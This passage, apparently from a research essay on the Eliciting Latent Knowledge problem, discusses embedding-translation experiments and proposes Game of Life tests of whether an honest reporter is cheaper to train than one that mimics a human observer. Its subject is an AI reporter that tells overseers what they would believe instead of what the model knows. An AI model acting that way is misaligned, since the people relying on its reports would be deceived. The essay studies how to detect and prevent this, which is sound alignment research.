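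The failure on medical records matters more for ELK than the success on ordinary text, because a translator that works on familiar material can fail on the unusual cases where a vault's owner most needs it. Most of the models were also of similar size, so the experiment provides little evidence about moving from a weaker model to a stronger one. Researchers who train their own predictors don't need a method that works without matched inputs. They would need one to link a person to M₁, where matched internal states don't exist, but vec2vec requires a large sample of vectors from each side, and nobody can collect those from the concepts in a person's head.

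Passing all four tests, like a high neighbour score, wouldn't show that a mapping can distinguish a fake from the real thing. Even a perfect translation of embeddings would give the vault's owner only an accurate account of the footage.

### Measuring the step condition

The step condition compares the cost of updating a direct translator with the cost of turning it into something else, and none of these experiments measured both. The Game of Life would again be a convenient place to do so. Experimenters could train a series of predictors that starts with one built around the table of objects and ends with one that tracks individual cells. At each size they would take an honest reporter for the previous predictor and measure two things:

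- how much further training it needs to answer correctly from the new predictor's state, using true labels;
- how much it needs to reproduce the answers of an observer who sees only the block totals.

If the first quantity stays well below the second throughout, the induction would look sound for this series. If the first quantity jumps at some size while the forecasts barely change, the predictor has probably acquired a new mode. The experimenters could then repeat that step using only labels an observer could give, and see whether the reporter becomes the kind of mixture that ARC predicts. They could also look inside the predictor for a translator between objects and cells. Finding one would support the reply to ARC's counterexample, especially if it formed without any reward for translating.
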